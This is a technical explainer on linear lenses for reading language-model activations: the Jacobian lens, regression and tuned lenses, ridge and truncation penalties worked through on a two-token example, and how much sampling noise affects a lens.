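Numerical analysts use the discrete Picard condition to judge whether such a solution is meaningful. It requires the coefficients $|\langle u_i, y\rangle|$ to shrink, on average, faster than the singular values $\sigma_i$. Noise typically makes the coefficients level off while the singular values keep falling, and the later terms of the sum are then mostly magnified error.

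A formula from Ostrow and colleagues shows why lens vectors do not need this condition. With $g_w$ as shorthand for $\Gamma u_w$, it expands a token's lens vector as

$$d_\ell(w) = J_\ell^{\top} g_w = \sum_i \sigma_i \langle u_i, g_w\rangle v_i.$$

Each lens vector is a weighted sum of the input directions $v_i$. The weight of each direction depends on how strongly the later layers respond to it, measured by $\sigma_i$, and on how well that response lines up with the token. The transpose therefore suppresses directions with small $\sigma_i$, while the inverse would give the same sum with $1/\sigma_i$ in place of $\sigma_i$ and amplify them. An unembedding row that points in a generic direction has coefficients of similar size for all $i$, so it would fail the Picard condition.

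When the Jacobian's singular values are uneven, different tokens' lens vectors can become hard to tell apart. For example, two tokens might have orthogonal vectors $g_w$, with coefficients $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ along two output directions. If the singular values for those directions are 1 and 0.16, the lens vectors have components $(1, 0.16)$ and $(1, -0.16)$. Their cosine is 0.95, so the two tokens look almost alike at this layer.

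For a regression lens, the Picard condition concerns the covariance. Let $q_i$ be a unit direction along which the activations have variance $\lambda_i$, chosen so that the activations' components along different $q_i$ are uncorrelated. The regression formula $W^* = \text{Cov}(y,h)\,C^{-1}$ then becomes

$$W^* q_i = \frac{\text{Cov}(y,h)\,q_i}{\lambda_i}.$$

The condition requires the numerator to shrink faster than $\lambda_i$. If the covariances are estimated from $n$ independent samples, the random error in the numerator is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_i/n}$. Dividing by $\lambda_i$ makes the error in the lens roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\lambda_i}$, so a direction with one ten-thousandth the variance of another has an error about 100 times larger. The condition can fail even with perfect data, because it requires the output to depend less and less on directions as their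 variance decreases, and nothing in a network's design guarantees this.

### Which directions survive averaging

Ostrow and colleagues split the strength of an averaged Jacobian along a direction into three factors. Let $K_{c,\tau}$ be the Jacobian in context $c$ for an output $\tau$ tokens later, and let $G_c$ be its average over $\tau$. For a unit direction $v$, define

$$a(v) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K_{c,\tau}v\rVert, \qquad \rho_\tau(v) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G_c v\rVert}{a(v)}, \qquad \rho_c(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_c G_c v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G_c v\rVert}.$$

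The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the response to a small change along $v$. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is high when the response points the same way at every later token, as it might for the topic of a document, and low when it changes from word to word. The context coherence $\rho_c$ is high when the response is similar in different texts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. In the product of the three factors, everything except $\lVert \mathbb{E}_c G_c v\rVert$ cancels, and this is the length of $Jv$. The leading singular value is therefore

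$$\sigma_1(J) = \max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1} \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v).$$

Later singular directions maximize the same product of magnitude and the two coherences, while staying perpendicular to the earlier ones. A direction with magnitude 0.8 and both coherences at 0.9 scores about 0.65, so it ranks above a stronger but less consistent direction with magnitude 2 and coherences of 0.5 and 0.3, which scores 0.3.

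This formula is an identity, so no experiment could refute it, but experiments can show how its factors behave in real models. Ostrow and colleagues took the top 50 J-lens directions in each of their four models and measured the factors on new text, with outputs up to 128 tokens ahead. All three factors fell steadily from the first direction to the last, and the J-lens directions were consistently more coherent than random ones. The directions of greatest activation variance sometimes had large magnitudes too, and in Qwen3-14B their magnitudes matched those of the J-lens directions after the fifth direction. That model also had the steepest decline in all three factors, which suggests that its coherent responses occupy fewer directions.

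They also tested whether changing one factor changes the lens by training two-layer transformers on sequences generated by three hidden variables. The variables kept their course from one step to the next with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. A more persistent variable affects more of the later tokens, so it should have a larger magnitude. The J-lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in every training run. When the variables instead rotated at different speeds, which changes lag coherence, the order was correct in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second.

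Ostrow and colleagues use an example with two perpendicular directions to prove that the singular values do not determine how much variance a direction explains. The response along the first direction is always the same, while the response along the second flips sign between contexts and from one token to the next. Averaging cancels the second response, so the lens keeps only the first direction. If the activations have variance 0.01 along the first direction and 1 along the second, the lens explains about 1 percent of the variance. Swapping the two variances raises this to 99 percent without changing any Jacobian.

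Gurnee and colleagues found a similar mismatch between variance and effect on the output in Sonnet 4.5. They split the activation pattern for a concept into the part that a sum of 16 lens vectors could express and the remainder. The lens part contained a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the pattern's variance. But when they used it to swap the concept the model was representing for another, the new concept reached the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder at the same strength. The response to such a direction would be hardest for a regression lens to estimate if the direction also had low variance across ordinary text.

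An ordinary readout depends on both spectra. Across activations, the term $\sigma_i \langle v_i, h\rangle u_i$ has variance $\sigma_i^2\,v_i^{\top} C v_i$. A direction with a singular value of 0.1 and an activation variance of 10,000 contributes 400 times as much variance as one with a singular value of 5 and an activation variance of 0.01. So removing the smallest singular values may remove a large part of the lens's output.

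### Directions that activations never visit

If activations never vary along a direction, that direction is in the null space of their covariance. The recorded activations then can't determine how a regression lens should respond to it. The J-lens still gives a derivative along that direction, but it describes the effect of inputs that the layer never receives.

Real activations are unlikely to fill a flat subspace exactly. Mackey and colleagues instead model them as lying on a curved surface, or manifold, with fewer dimensions than the residual stream. At each point, tangent directions run along the surface and normal directions leave it. If $P_T$ and $P_N$ are the projections onto these two sets of directions, the lens splits into two parts:

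$$\mathbb{E}[J] = \mathbb{E}[J P_T] + \mathbb{E}[J P_N].$$

They prove that the model's behavior on real activations does not determine the normal part. Let $f$ be the function that the later layers compute, and let $B$ be any matrix that maps to zero every direction that is tangent to the surface at almost every point. Then there is a smooth function $g$ that agrees with $f$ everywhere on the surface but whose averaged Jacobian differs from that of $f$ by $B$. If no direction is tangent almost everywhere, $B$ can be any matrix.

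A circle makes the result concrete. Suppose that the activations $x$ are spread evenly over the unit circle in a plane, and define

$$g(x) = f(x) + (\lVert x\rVert^2 - 1)\,Bx.$$

On the circle, the term in parentheses is zero, so $f$ and $g$ have the same outputs. The added term's derivative there is $2Bxx^{\top}$. The average of $xx^{\top}$ over the circle is half the identity, so the averaged Jacobian changes by $B$. Comparing $x^3$ with $x$ at +1 and −1 worked the same way.

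Each activation on the circle is normal to it, so changing the normal part of the matrix can change the readouts of real activations. This depends on the circle's curvature. If the activations instead filled a flat plane through the origin, every direction in the plane would be tangent, so $B$ would have to be zero on the plane. The matrix could still change, but $Bh$ would be zero for every real activation, so no readout would change.

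The theorem guarantees only that a suitable smooth function exists, and a trained transformer might not be able to implement it. Mackey and colleagues stress that a network's limited capacity and its training constrain how it behaves away from the surface, and they find that much of the lens's useful signal comes from the normal part. They also made a small change to the weights of Llama-3.2 3B that altered a J-lens readout while leaving the outputs almost unchanged. Agreement with the model's ordinary outputs therefore cannot validate the normal part of a lens; validation requires interventions that push activations off the surface.

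In the three models that Mackey and colleagues studied, averaging cancelled more of the tangent part in later layers, especially in the Qwen and Llama models. In the coherence theory's terms, the model's responses to changes along the surface can be large in each context but so inconsistent across contexts that they cancel when averaged.

### Editing with nearly parallel lens vectors

Swapping two concepts requires inverting the small matrix $V^{\top}V$, where $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ contains their lens vectors. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is $\rho$, then

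$$(V^{\top}V)^{-1} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -\rho\\ -\rho & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the activation varies randomly, with equal variance in every direction. The variance of each concept's coordinate is then $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times what it would be if the vectors were perpendicular. For $\rho = 0.95$, this factor is about 10. The errors in the two coordinates also have a correlation of −0.95, so when one coordinate is too high, the other is usually too low. An analyst who reads these coordinates as the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in an activation could easily be misled.

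The swap itself is more stable than the coordinates. With lens vectors of equal length, exchanging the coordinates changes the activation by

$$h_{\text{new}} - h = -2\langle e, h\rangle\,e, \qquad e = \frac{v_s - v_t}{\lVert v_s - v_t\rVert}.$$

When $v_s$ and $v_t$ have equal lengths, the coordinate swap is a reflection, so it leaves the length of the activation unchanged. The large errors in the coordinates cancel because they multiply the short vector $v_s - v_t$. When the lengths differ, the errors cancel only partly. If one vector is twice as long as the other and their cosine is 0.95, the swap can lengthen an activation by a factor of up to 5, compared with 2 for perpendicular vectors. Scaling both vectors to length 1 before the swap avoids this problem. Wang and Reid normalize the lens directions they use for edits.

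A stable swap may still be too weak to change the answer. If an activation consists of one unit of $v_s$, replacing it with $v_t$ moves the activation by 0.32 when the cosine is 0.95, compared with 1.41 when the vectors are perpendicular. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps between countries produced the intended answer in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between numbers never did. Doubling the strength of failed swaps often produced the intended answer. The number swaps could have failed partly because the lens vectors for numbers are nearly parallel, but this is a guess.

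Conditioning gets worse when a decomposition uses more than two similar vectors. If 25 lens vectors all have a cosine of 0.95 with one another, the variance of each coefficient in an ordinary least-squares fit is about 19 times what it would be for perpendicular vectors. Requiring nonnegative coefficients, as Gurnee and colleagues do, prevents large positive and negative coefficients from canceling, but it doesn't determine which of several near-synonyms should receive the weight.

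## What do ridge, truncated SVD and other penalties do to a readout?

The most direct way to penalize a J-lens has no effect on its readouts. The average Jacobian $J$ is the matrix $W$ with the smallest average squared distance from the individual Jacobians $D$. With a ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$, the problem becomes

$$\min_W\; \mathbb{E}\lVert D - W\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2,$$

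where $\lVert W\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W$. The solution is $J/(1+\lambda)$, a uniform rescaling that the final normalization cancels. Ridge regression on recorded activations can change the ranking, because it shrinks each direction by an amount that depends on the variance of the activations along it.

### Filter factors

As before, let $q_i$ be perpendicular directions along which the activations' components are uncorrelated. Write $s_i$ for the variance along $q_i$, which leaves the letter $\lambda$ free for the penalty. A ridge-penalized regression lens minimizes

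$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - (Wh + b)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2,$$

and the solution is

$$W_\lambda = \text{Cov}(y,h)\,(C+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

*Closed-Form Last Layer Optimization* (2025) derives a formula of the same form for the last layer of a neural network. Along each direction $q_i$, the penalty multiplies the unpenalized lens $W^*$ by a number between 0 and 1, the filter factor:

$$W_\lambda q_i = f_i\,W^* q_i, \qquad f_i = \frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda}.$$

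Ridge keeps almost all of the original response in directions with variance far above $\lambda$, half of it where the variance equals $\lambda$, and almost none where the variance is far below $\lambda$. It also makes the inversion more stable by lowering the condition number from $s_{\max}/s_{\min}$ to $(s_{\max}+\lambda)/(s_{\min}+\lambda)$.

Timmermans and Alvarez (2026) note in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* that mathematicians had already used similar ideas for integral equations and ill-posed problems, which is why ridge is also called Tikhonov regularization. They also note that $\lambda$ can be slightly negative, as long as the penalized problem still has a unique minimum. The factors then exceed 1 and are largest for the directions with the least variance.

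Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give the filter factor a statistical meaning. If the coefficients of a regression are independent draws from a Gaussian centered at zero and the outputs contain Gaussian noise, the most probable coefficients given the data are the ridge solution, with $\lambda$ equal to the noise variance divided by the prior variance of the coefficients. The filter factor in each direction is $\text{SNR}/(1+\text{SNR})$, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. This is the gain of a Wiener filter, which determines how much weight to give a noisy measurement. Bandeira and colleagues sum the squared errors over samples instead of averaging them, so with $n$ samples their $\lambda$ must be $n$ times as large to produce the same lens.

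Truncation uses the same directions but keeps or drops each one entirely. Principal component regression sets $f_i = 1$ for the $k$ directions with the most variance and $f_i = 0$ for the rest. *Why Learning Rediscovers the Closed-Form Diagonal Regularizer* (2026) groups Tikhonov regularization, truncated SVD and Landweber iteration (a form of gradient descent) together because each applies a fixed shrinkage profile to the components of the solution.

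### The same filter on an average Jacobian

Under the Gaussian assumptions of *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, $\text{Cov}(y,h)$ equals $JC$. Substituting this into the ridge formula suggests a filtered J-lens:

$$J_\lambda = J\,C\,(C+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

This matrix is hypothetical, and no published lens appears to use it. The most similar published method is the template lens of Gurnee and colleagues, whose ridge term applies the same factors $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$ to each template.

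The formula still has a meaning when activations are not Gaussian. $J_\lambda$ is the matrix $W$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J(h-\mu) - W(h-\mu)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2.$$

The penalized matrix reproduces the J-lens's output on real activations as closely as a small matrix can. Off-manifold directions contribute nothing to the first term of the objective, so the penalty removes them entirely.

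Reading an activation with $J_\lambda$ is also the same as filtering the activation first and then applying the ordinary J-lens:

$$J_\lambda h = J\,\big[C(C+\lambda I)^{-1}h\big].$$

For activations with mean zero, the expression in brackets is a Wiener filter. It would give the best linear estimate of the true activation if the recording contained added random noise of variance $\lambda$ in every direction. But an activation recorded directly from the model has no such noise, so the filter can only discard content that the model represents. Using it assumes that low-variance content matters less.

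### Two tokens and two directions

A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose that a layer has two coordinates, both with mean zero, and that the vocabulary has one token for each output coordinate. Let

$$C = \text{diag}(100, 1), \qquad J = \text{diag}(0.1, 1), \qquad h = (10, 1.5).$$

The activation is one standard deviation from the mean in the first coordinate and one and a half in the second. The J-lens scores token one at $0.1 \times 10 = 1.0$ and token two at $1 \times 1.5 = 1.5$, so token two ranks first.

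Filtering the lens with $\lambda = 4$ gives factors of $100/104 \approx 0.96$ and $1/5 = 0.2$, so the scores become 0.96 and 0.30. Token one now ranks first, although neither the model nor the activation has changed. The order already reverses at $\lambda \approx 0.51$. For a model that is exactly linear in $h$, a regression lens would give the same numbers.

The result depends on the scale of the coordinates. In this example, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting makes the covariance the identity. Both factors are then $1/(1+\lambda)$, and no value of $\lambda$ changes the ranking. Statisticians often standardize predictors before ridge regression, so a routine preprocessing step determines whether the penalty can change the ranking here. In a real layer the coordinates are correlated, so standardizing them one by one would weaken the penalty's effect but not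 remove it.

The example also gives each token its own direction, which real lenses do not. A filter generally rotates the lens vectors. If a token's lens vector pointed equally along both coordinates, filtering would reduce its angle to the high-variance coordinate from 45 degrees to about 12. The filtered lens would then score that token almost entirely by the high-variance coordinate.

### What happens when the penalty is very strong?

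*Fractional Ridge Regression* (2025) notes that in ordinary regression, both ridge and lasso solutions shrink to the zero vector as the penalty grows. The lasso penalizes absolute values instead of squares. If a lens worked this way, all of its scores would approach zero and every token would become equally likely.

The final normalization prevents this. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* writes it as $N(z) = \Gamma z / r(z)$, where $r(z)$ is the root-mean-square size of the coordinates of $z$. For large $\lambda$, the matrix $(C+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$, and the normalization removes the factor $1/\lambda$. If the readout uses only the matrix $W_\lambda$, without the constant vector, it approaches

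$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,N(\text{Cov}(y,h)\,h)\big).$$

One could call this a covariance readout. It weights each component of the activation by how strongly it covaries with the output, without dividing by the component's own variance, so high-variance directions dominate. For the filtered J-lens, the limit is $JCh$ instead of $\text{Cov}(y,h)\,h$. In the example this limit is $(100, 1.5)$, so the ranking becomes more lopsided as the penalty grows.

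The probabilities show it too. With $\Gamma$ equal to the identity, the unfiltered lens gives token one a probability of 40 percent. This rises to 72 percent at $\lambda = 4$ and approaches 80 percent in the limit, whereas without normalization it would approach 50 percent. A lens with far too strong a penalty can therefore look confident. (In practice, implementations add a tiny constant to $r(z)$ to avoid dividing by zero. An extreme penalty would eventually flatten the probabilities, but the order of the tokens would survive.)

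Similarly, as the template lens's ridge term grows, the template for a word approaches the direction of $\mu_w - \mu$, the plain difference between the average activation before that word and the overall average.

Adding the constant vector changes the limit. Since the penalty applies only to $W$, the fitted constant is $b_\lambda = \mathbb{E}[y] - W_\lambda\mu$, and the lens's output is

$$W_\lambda h + b_\lambda = \mathbb{E}[y] + W_\lambda(h-\mu).$$

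*Nonparametric Generalized Ridge Regression* (2023) describes ridge as a fit that pivots about the mean of the inputs as its slopes shrink. When the slopes reach zero, only $\mathbb{E}[y]$ remains, and the lens returns the same list of tokens for every activation. For a lens trained on KL divergence, like the tuned lens, the best constant prediction is the average of the model's output distributions, as closely as a single vector can express it. That average is roughly the frequency of each token in text.

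Leaving out the constant vector during fitting is not quite the same as dropping it afterwards. If the activations have a nonzero mean, a lens fitted without a constant has a strong-penalty limit proportional to

$$\text{Cov}(y,h)\,h + (\mu^{\top}h)\,\mathbb{E}[y].$$

When all activations share a large common component, $\mu^{\top}h$ is large and positive, and the second term can be much larger than the first. The average prediction then enters the readout indirectly.

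### Shrinking towards a matrix other than zero

An ordinary ridge penalty pulls the lens towards the zero matrix. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) states explicitly that the ridge regression prior centers every coefficient at zero. Zero is an odd starting point for a transformer, because the correct lens would be the identity if the later layers did nothing.

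Replacing $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$ with $\lambda\lVert W - T\rVert^2$ pulls the lens towards any chosen target $T$. *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets* (2020) uses this method for ordinary regression under the name targeted ridge estimation. For a lens, the solution is

$$W = (\text{Cov}(y,h) + \lambda T)(C+\lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad W q_i = f_i\,W^*q_i + (1-f_i)\,T q_i.$$

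Along each direction, the lens is a weighted average of the regression estimate and the target, with the same filter factors as before. Directions with plenty of variance follow the data, and the others fall back on the target. With $T = I$, the formula becomes

$$W = (\text{Cov}(y,h) + \lambda I)(C+\lambda I)^{-1},$$

which tends to the identity as $\lambda$ grows. The limit of this penalty is therefore the logit lens.

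In the example, $\text{Cov}(y,h) = JC = \text{diag}(10, 1)$. If the penalty shrinks the lens towards the identity, then at $\lambda = 4$ its diagonal entries are $14/104 \approx 0.135$ and $5/5 = 1$. The scores are about 1.35 and 1.5, so token two still leads. At $\lambda = 100$ the entries are 0.55 and 1, and token one leads by 5.5 to 1.5. The order reverses at $\lambda \approx 5.9$, more than eleven times the penalty needed when shrinking towards zero. This reversal happens because token one's score rises while token two's stays the same, whereas shrinking towards zero reverses the order by lowering token two's score.

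In this case the penalty makes the matrix larger by moving its first entry from 0.1 towards 1. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* calls "shrinkage" a misnomer when the target is further from the origin than the unpenalized estimate. The penalized estimate still varies less from sample to sample, because the penalty pulls it towards a fixed point.

The direct penalty on the Jacobians, which had no effect before, does change the readout when its target is the identity. Minimizing $\mathbb{E}\lVert D-W\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W - I\rVert^2$ gives $(J+\lambda I)/(1+\lambda)$, which after normalization is a blend of the J-lens and the logit lens that doesn't depend on the covariance. In the example, token one takes the lead at $\lambda \approx 0.06$, because the logit lens term counts its large activation in full.

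*Finite-Sample Risk Approximation and Risk-Consistent Tuning for Generalized Ridge Estimation* (2025) finds that targets closer to the true coefficients produce less bias and a larger drop in error. An imperfect target can still help if $\lambda$ suits it, which depends on sampling error and how the penalty is selected. For the J-lens, the identity is a close target near the output, where the averaged Jacobian approaches it, but a poor one in early layers, because J-lens vectors there are nearly orthogonal to logit-lens vectors.

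A regression lens could also use the average Jacobian as its target, $T = J$. The lens would then fit the recorded activations in directions where they vary and match the measured derivatives in directions where they do not. It would be an ordinary regression lens at $\lambda = 0$ and approach the J-lens as $\lambda \to \infty$. It would avoid predicting no change when an edit pushes the activation off the manifold, but it would still pick up correlations along the high-variance directions.

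Training can impose a target without any penalty term, if it stops early. *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models* (2026) works out where gradient descent on a ridge objective stands after $t$ steps of size $\eta$, starting from zero. Without the ridge term, its result reduces to the filter factor

$$f_i = 1 - (1-\eta s_i)^t.$$

If training starts from the identity, the remaining share $1 - f_i$ stays at the identity. Suppose the step size is $1/s_{\max}$ and training lasts 250 steps, as in Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens training. A direction with a hundredth of the largest variance would cover 92 percent of the distance to the regression solution, but one with a ten-thousandth would cover only 2.5 percent. These figures assume a squared-error loss and plain gradient descent, so they only illustrate what may happen to a tuned lens, which minimizes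 KL divergence.

The effect of explicit weight decay also depends on how the code represents the lens. Decay pulls the lens towards zero if the code stores the full matrix, and towards the logit lens if it stores only the difference from the identity.

### Truncation in three metrics

Truncating a lens requires choosing a matrix to define the weak directions, such as the average Jacobian or the covariance, and this choice can reverse which token scores higher. In the example, the average Jacobian's top singular value is 1, in the second coordinate. Keeping only that term gives token one a score of 0 and token two a score of 1.5. The covariance's top direction is the first coordinate, and keeping only that direction gives token one a score of 1.0 and token two a score of 0.

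| Method | Token one | Token two | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens | 1.0 | 1.5 | Two |
| Ridge towards zero, λ = 4 | 0.96 | 0.30 | One |
| Ridge towards zero, limit (rescaled) | 100 | 1.5 | One |
| Ridge towards identity, λ = 4 | 1.35 | 1.5 | Two |
| Ridge towards identity, λ = 100 | 5.5 | 1.5 | One |
| Logit lens | 10 | 1.5 | One |
| Top singular direction of $J$ only | 0 | 1.5 | Two |
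| Top covariance direction only | 1.0 | 0 | One |

A softer method subtracts a fixed amount from every singular value of $J$ and sets any negative results to zero. In the example, subtracting 0.1 gives scores of 0 and 1.35, which normalize to the same readout that truncation gives. In a real lens, as Ostrow and colleagues point out, each token's lens vector mixes many singular directions. Truncating $J$ therefore removes the terms with small singular values from every token's vector, and neither method simply deletes words.

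The two truncations disagree because each uses only one of the two matrices, while an ordinary readout depends on both. The matrix $JC^{1/2}$ combines them, where $C^{1/2}$ is the symmetric square root of $C$. In the example, $C$ has a condition number of 100 and $J$ has one of 10, but $JC^{1/2} = \text{diag}(0.1 \times 10,\; 1 \times 1)$ is the identity, with a condition number of 1. By this measure neither direction is weak, so there is no reason to drop either.

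Reduced-rank regression is truncation by this third measure. It looks for the best lens whose matrix has rank at most $r$. Any lens $W$, with its best constant vector, has a prediction error of

$$\text{constant} + \lVert (W^* - W)\,C^{1/2}\rVert^2,$$

so the best choice comes from truncating the SVD of $W^*C^{1/2}$ instead of that of $W^*$. Undoing the multiplication by $C^{1/2}$ leaves a simple formula:

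$$W_r = P_r W^*,$$

where $P_r$ projects onto the top $r$ left singular vectors of $W^*C^{1/2}$. In practice one fits the full lens, applies it to real activations, finds the $r$ output directions in which the results vary most, and discards the rest.

Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, explain the method to neuroscientists, who use it to study how one brain region drives another. In their example, an output responds twice as strongly to the first of two inputs as to the second. If the inputs have equal variance, truncating the weights and reduced-rank regression both keep the first. If the second input has nine times the variance, it contributes 9 units of output variance against 4 for the first, so reduced-rank regression keeps the second, while truncating the weights still keeps the first. Principal component regression would also keep the second,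 but only because of its variance. It assumes that the inputs that vary most are also the most predictive, which Wu and Pillow note is not always true.

The same recipe works for a J-lens if one replaces $W^*$ with $J$. In the two-token example, each direction contributes exactly one unit of output variance, so the best rank-one lens is not unique. The best lens would keep token two if the second coordinate's variance rose from 1 to 1.1, and token one if it fell to 0.9. Any method that must pick a single direction here would choose it based on a trivial difference.

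This measure still only covers variation in the final residual stream, and the unembedding may give some directions there very little weight. Truncating $W_U\,\Gamma\,J\,C^{1/2}$ would instead measure variation in the token scores, apart from the rescaling by $r(z)$. Wu and Pillow describe a related extension that weights output errors by the inverse of the noise covariance.

Wu and Pillow combine truncation with a ridge penalty by running the same steps from the ridge estimate instead of the least-squares one. They tested this on recordings of 111 neurons in one visual area of a primate's brain and 37 in another. Predictions on new data were best at rank 4 without the penalty. Adding it improved predictions at every rank, and they kept getting better as the rank increased to 7. A penalty on weak directions may therefore let a lens keep more of them.

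### Low rank around the identity

Truncation also has a target. Deleting a singular term of $J$ sends that direction to zero, while deleting a term of $J - I$ lets the direction pass through unchanged, as in the logit lens. In the example, $J - I = \text{diag}(-0.9, 0)$ has rank one, so keeping one term of it reproduces the J-lens exactly, whereas keeping one term of $J$ loses a token.

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) trains OmniLens, a regression lens like the tuned lens, whose matrix is the identity plus a correction of limited rank. On GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 coordinates, cutting a trained full-rank lens down to rank 64 raised its KL divergence at the final layer by 54 percent. Training at rank 64 from the start kept the divergence within 7 percent of the full-rank lens's.

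The full-rank correction was not close to low rank, as its best rank-64 approximation retained only 59 percent of its squared size. Pettyjohn and colleagues explain the gap by noting that two lenses need to agree only on activations the model produces, and only on differences that the unembedding preserves. The SVD of the correction ignores both restrictions, so it uses some of its 64 dimensions to fit entries that never affect a prediction.

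The freedom that makes low-rank lenses possible also means that how well a lens matches the model's output doesn't determine its readout. A rank-384 version of OmniLens had as many matrix parameters as the full-rank lens and nearly the same KL divergence from the model's output, averaged over the 12 layers (0.539 against 0.543). Yet the two lenses gave the same top token only 79 percent of the time.

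## How much of the error is sampling noise, and how much is bias?

A penalty makes an estimate less noisy but pulls it away from the value it would reach with unlimited data, so it is worthwhile only if the unpenalized estimate is noisy. It is not obvious why a J-lens would be noisy, because the network is deterministic and backpropagation computes each Jacobian exactly.

### What counts as noise in a deterministic network?

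The main source of noise is the choice of text. The J-lens is meant to be an average over all text of a certain kind, but researchers average over a limited number of prompts, and a different set would give a slightly different matrix. Some of this variation comes from the surrounding words, which can change what the later layers attend to and therefore change the Jacobian for the same word at the same position.

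Other positions also add a second kind of noise to a regression lens. Suppose again that the output is $y = Ah + Bc$, where $c$ stands for the activations at other positions. The part of $Bc$ that is predictable from $h$ biases the slope. The regression treats the rest as random error, even though the network computed it exactly. The J-lens avoids this error because the derivative holds $c$ fixed.

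Some implementations accept a third kind of noise to save computation. An exact Jacobian needs one backward pass per coordinate. A single backward pass can instead compute $r^{\top}D$, where $D$ is the Jacobian for the prompt and $r$ is a vector of random signs, +1 or −1. The matrix $r(r^{\top}D)$ equals $D$ on average, because the average of $rr^{\top}$ is the identity. *jspace-lenses*, a set of lenses on Hugging Face, uses an estimator of this kind. Its lens for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 4,096 coordinates, was computed from 32 projections and 1,000 prompts.

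The saving is smaller than it looks. With $k$ projections and $d$ coordinates, the expected squared error for one prompt is

$$\frac{d-1}{k}\,\lVert D\rVert^2,$$

which is 128 times the squared size of the Jacobian itself when $d = 4{,}096$ and $k = 32$. If the code draws new signs for each prompt, averaging over 1,000 prompts reduces this to about 0.13 times the average squared size. The same 32,000 backward passes would pay for exact Jacobians on about eight prompts, and the squared error of that average would be no larger. By this measure, random projections buy nothing at equal cost.

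The leading directions of a lens may tolerate the noise better than the full matrix does. *JLD* (2026) applies a Jacobian lens to an image encoder to measure how different two images look. It compares the subspaces that different fits select, where an overlap of 1 means they are identical. Using two random projections per image crop instead of the usual eight gave an overlap of 0.967, and using four gave 0.990. Fitting on 10 images instead of 100 gave 0.877, so the choice of images mattered more. Even then, the lens's correlation scores on development data changed by less than 0.002.

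### The best amount of shrinkage

Let $J$ be the average Jacobian over unlimited text, $\hat J$ the estimate from a finite sample, and $T$ a fixed target such as the identity. Shrinking the estimate towards the target gives

$$W = (1-\alpha)\hat J + \alpha T,$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Write $V = \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat J - J\rVert^2$ for the sampling variance and $B = \lVert T - J\rVert$ for the distance from the target to the true average. The error of $W$ is

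$$W - J = (1-\alpha)(\hat J - J) + \alpha(T - J).$$

The estimate is correct on average, so the cross term vanishes when we square this and take the expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert W - J\rVert^2 = (1-\alpha)^2 V + \alpha^2 B^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives the best amount of shrinkage:

$$\alpha = \frac{V}{V + B^2}.$$

At this value the error is $(1-\alpha)V$, so shrinkage removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the squared error. When the target is the identity, the direct penalty on the Jacobians has the solution $(\hat J + \lambda I)/(1+\lambda)$, and its best strength is $\lambda = V/B^2$.

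Suppose that $V = B^2$ when the lens uses 10 prompts. Then $\alpha = 0.5$, and shrinkage halves the squared error. If the prompts are independent, $V$ is inversely proportional to their number, so at 100 prompts $\alpha$ is 0.09. At 1,000 prompts it is about 0.01, and the best possible shrinkage reduces the squared error by about 1 percent.

Even this gain may not improve the readout. The formula also recommends some shrinkage towards the zero matrix, which lowers the matrix's error but, as before, doesn't change the ranking of tokens. Only error that changes the relative sizes of token scores matters for the readout.

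Both quantities in the formula can be estimated without knowing $J$. If one splits the prompts into two equal halves and computes a lens from each, the expected squared distance between the two lenses is $4V$, where $V$ is the variance of the lens from all the prompts. The expected squared distance from the full lens to the target is $V + B^2$. The ratio

$$\frac{\lVert \hat J_1 - \hat J_2\rVert^2}{4\,\lVert \hat J - T\rVert^2}$$

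therefore estimates $\alpha$. If the halves are a squared distance of 4 apart and the full lens is a squared distance of 100 from the identity, the estimate is 0.01.

### How many prompts are enough?

Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of prompts from 1 to 1,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how well the lens recovered known intermediates and how much the output changed when they removed a lens vector. With 10 prompts, the J-lens already beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more prompts helped only modestly.

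If noise had seriously damaged the 10-prompt lens, a hundred times more data should have improved it a lot. The gain was small, which suggests that at 1,000 prompts there is very little noise left for a penalty to remove. Individual readouts could still be unstable, because these scores average over many test items.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the geometry of a lens for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes text and images. The test measured how similarly the lens vectors were arranged in different layers. A single prompt already showed a broad division between early and late layers, and the results from 100 prompts closely resembled those from 1,000.

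The blog post *Anthropic's J-Lens* gives the most direct measurement of sampling noise. Its author fitted lenses for GPT-2 medium on separate halves of a set of prompts. The difference between the two lenses contains only their sampling errors, because the true average cancels. The error fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of prompts, as expected for independent samples. It was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, so layer 4 would need about 16 times as many prompts to reach the same precision.

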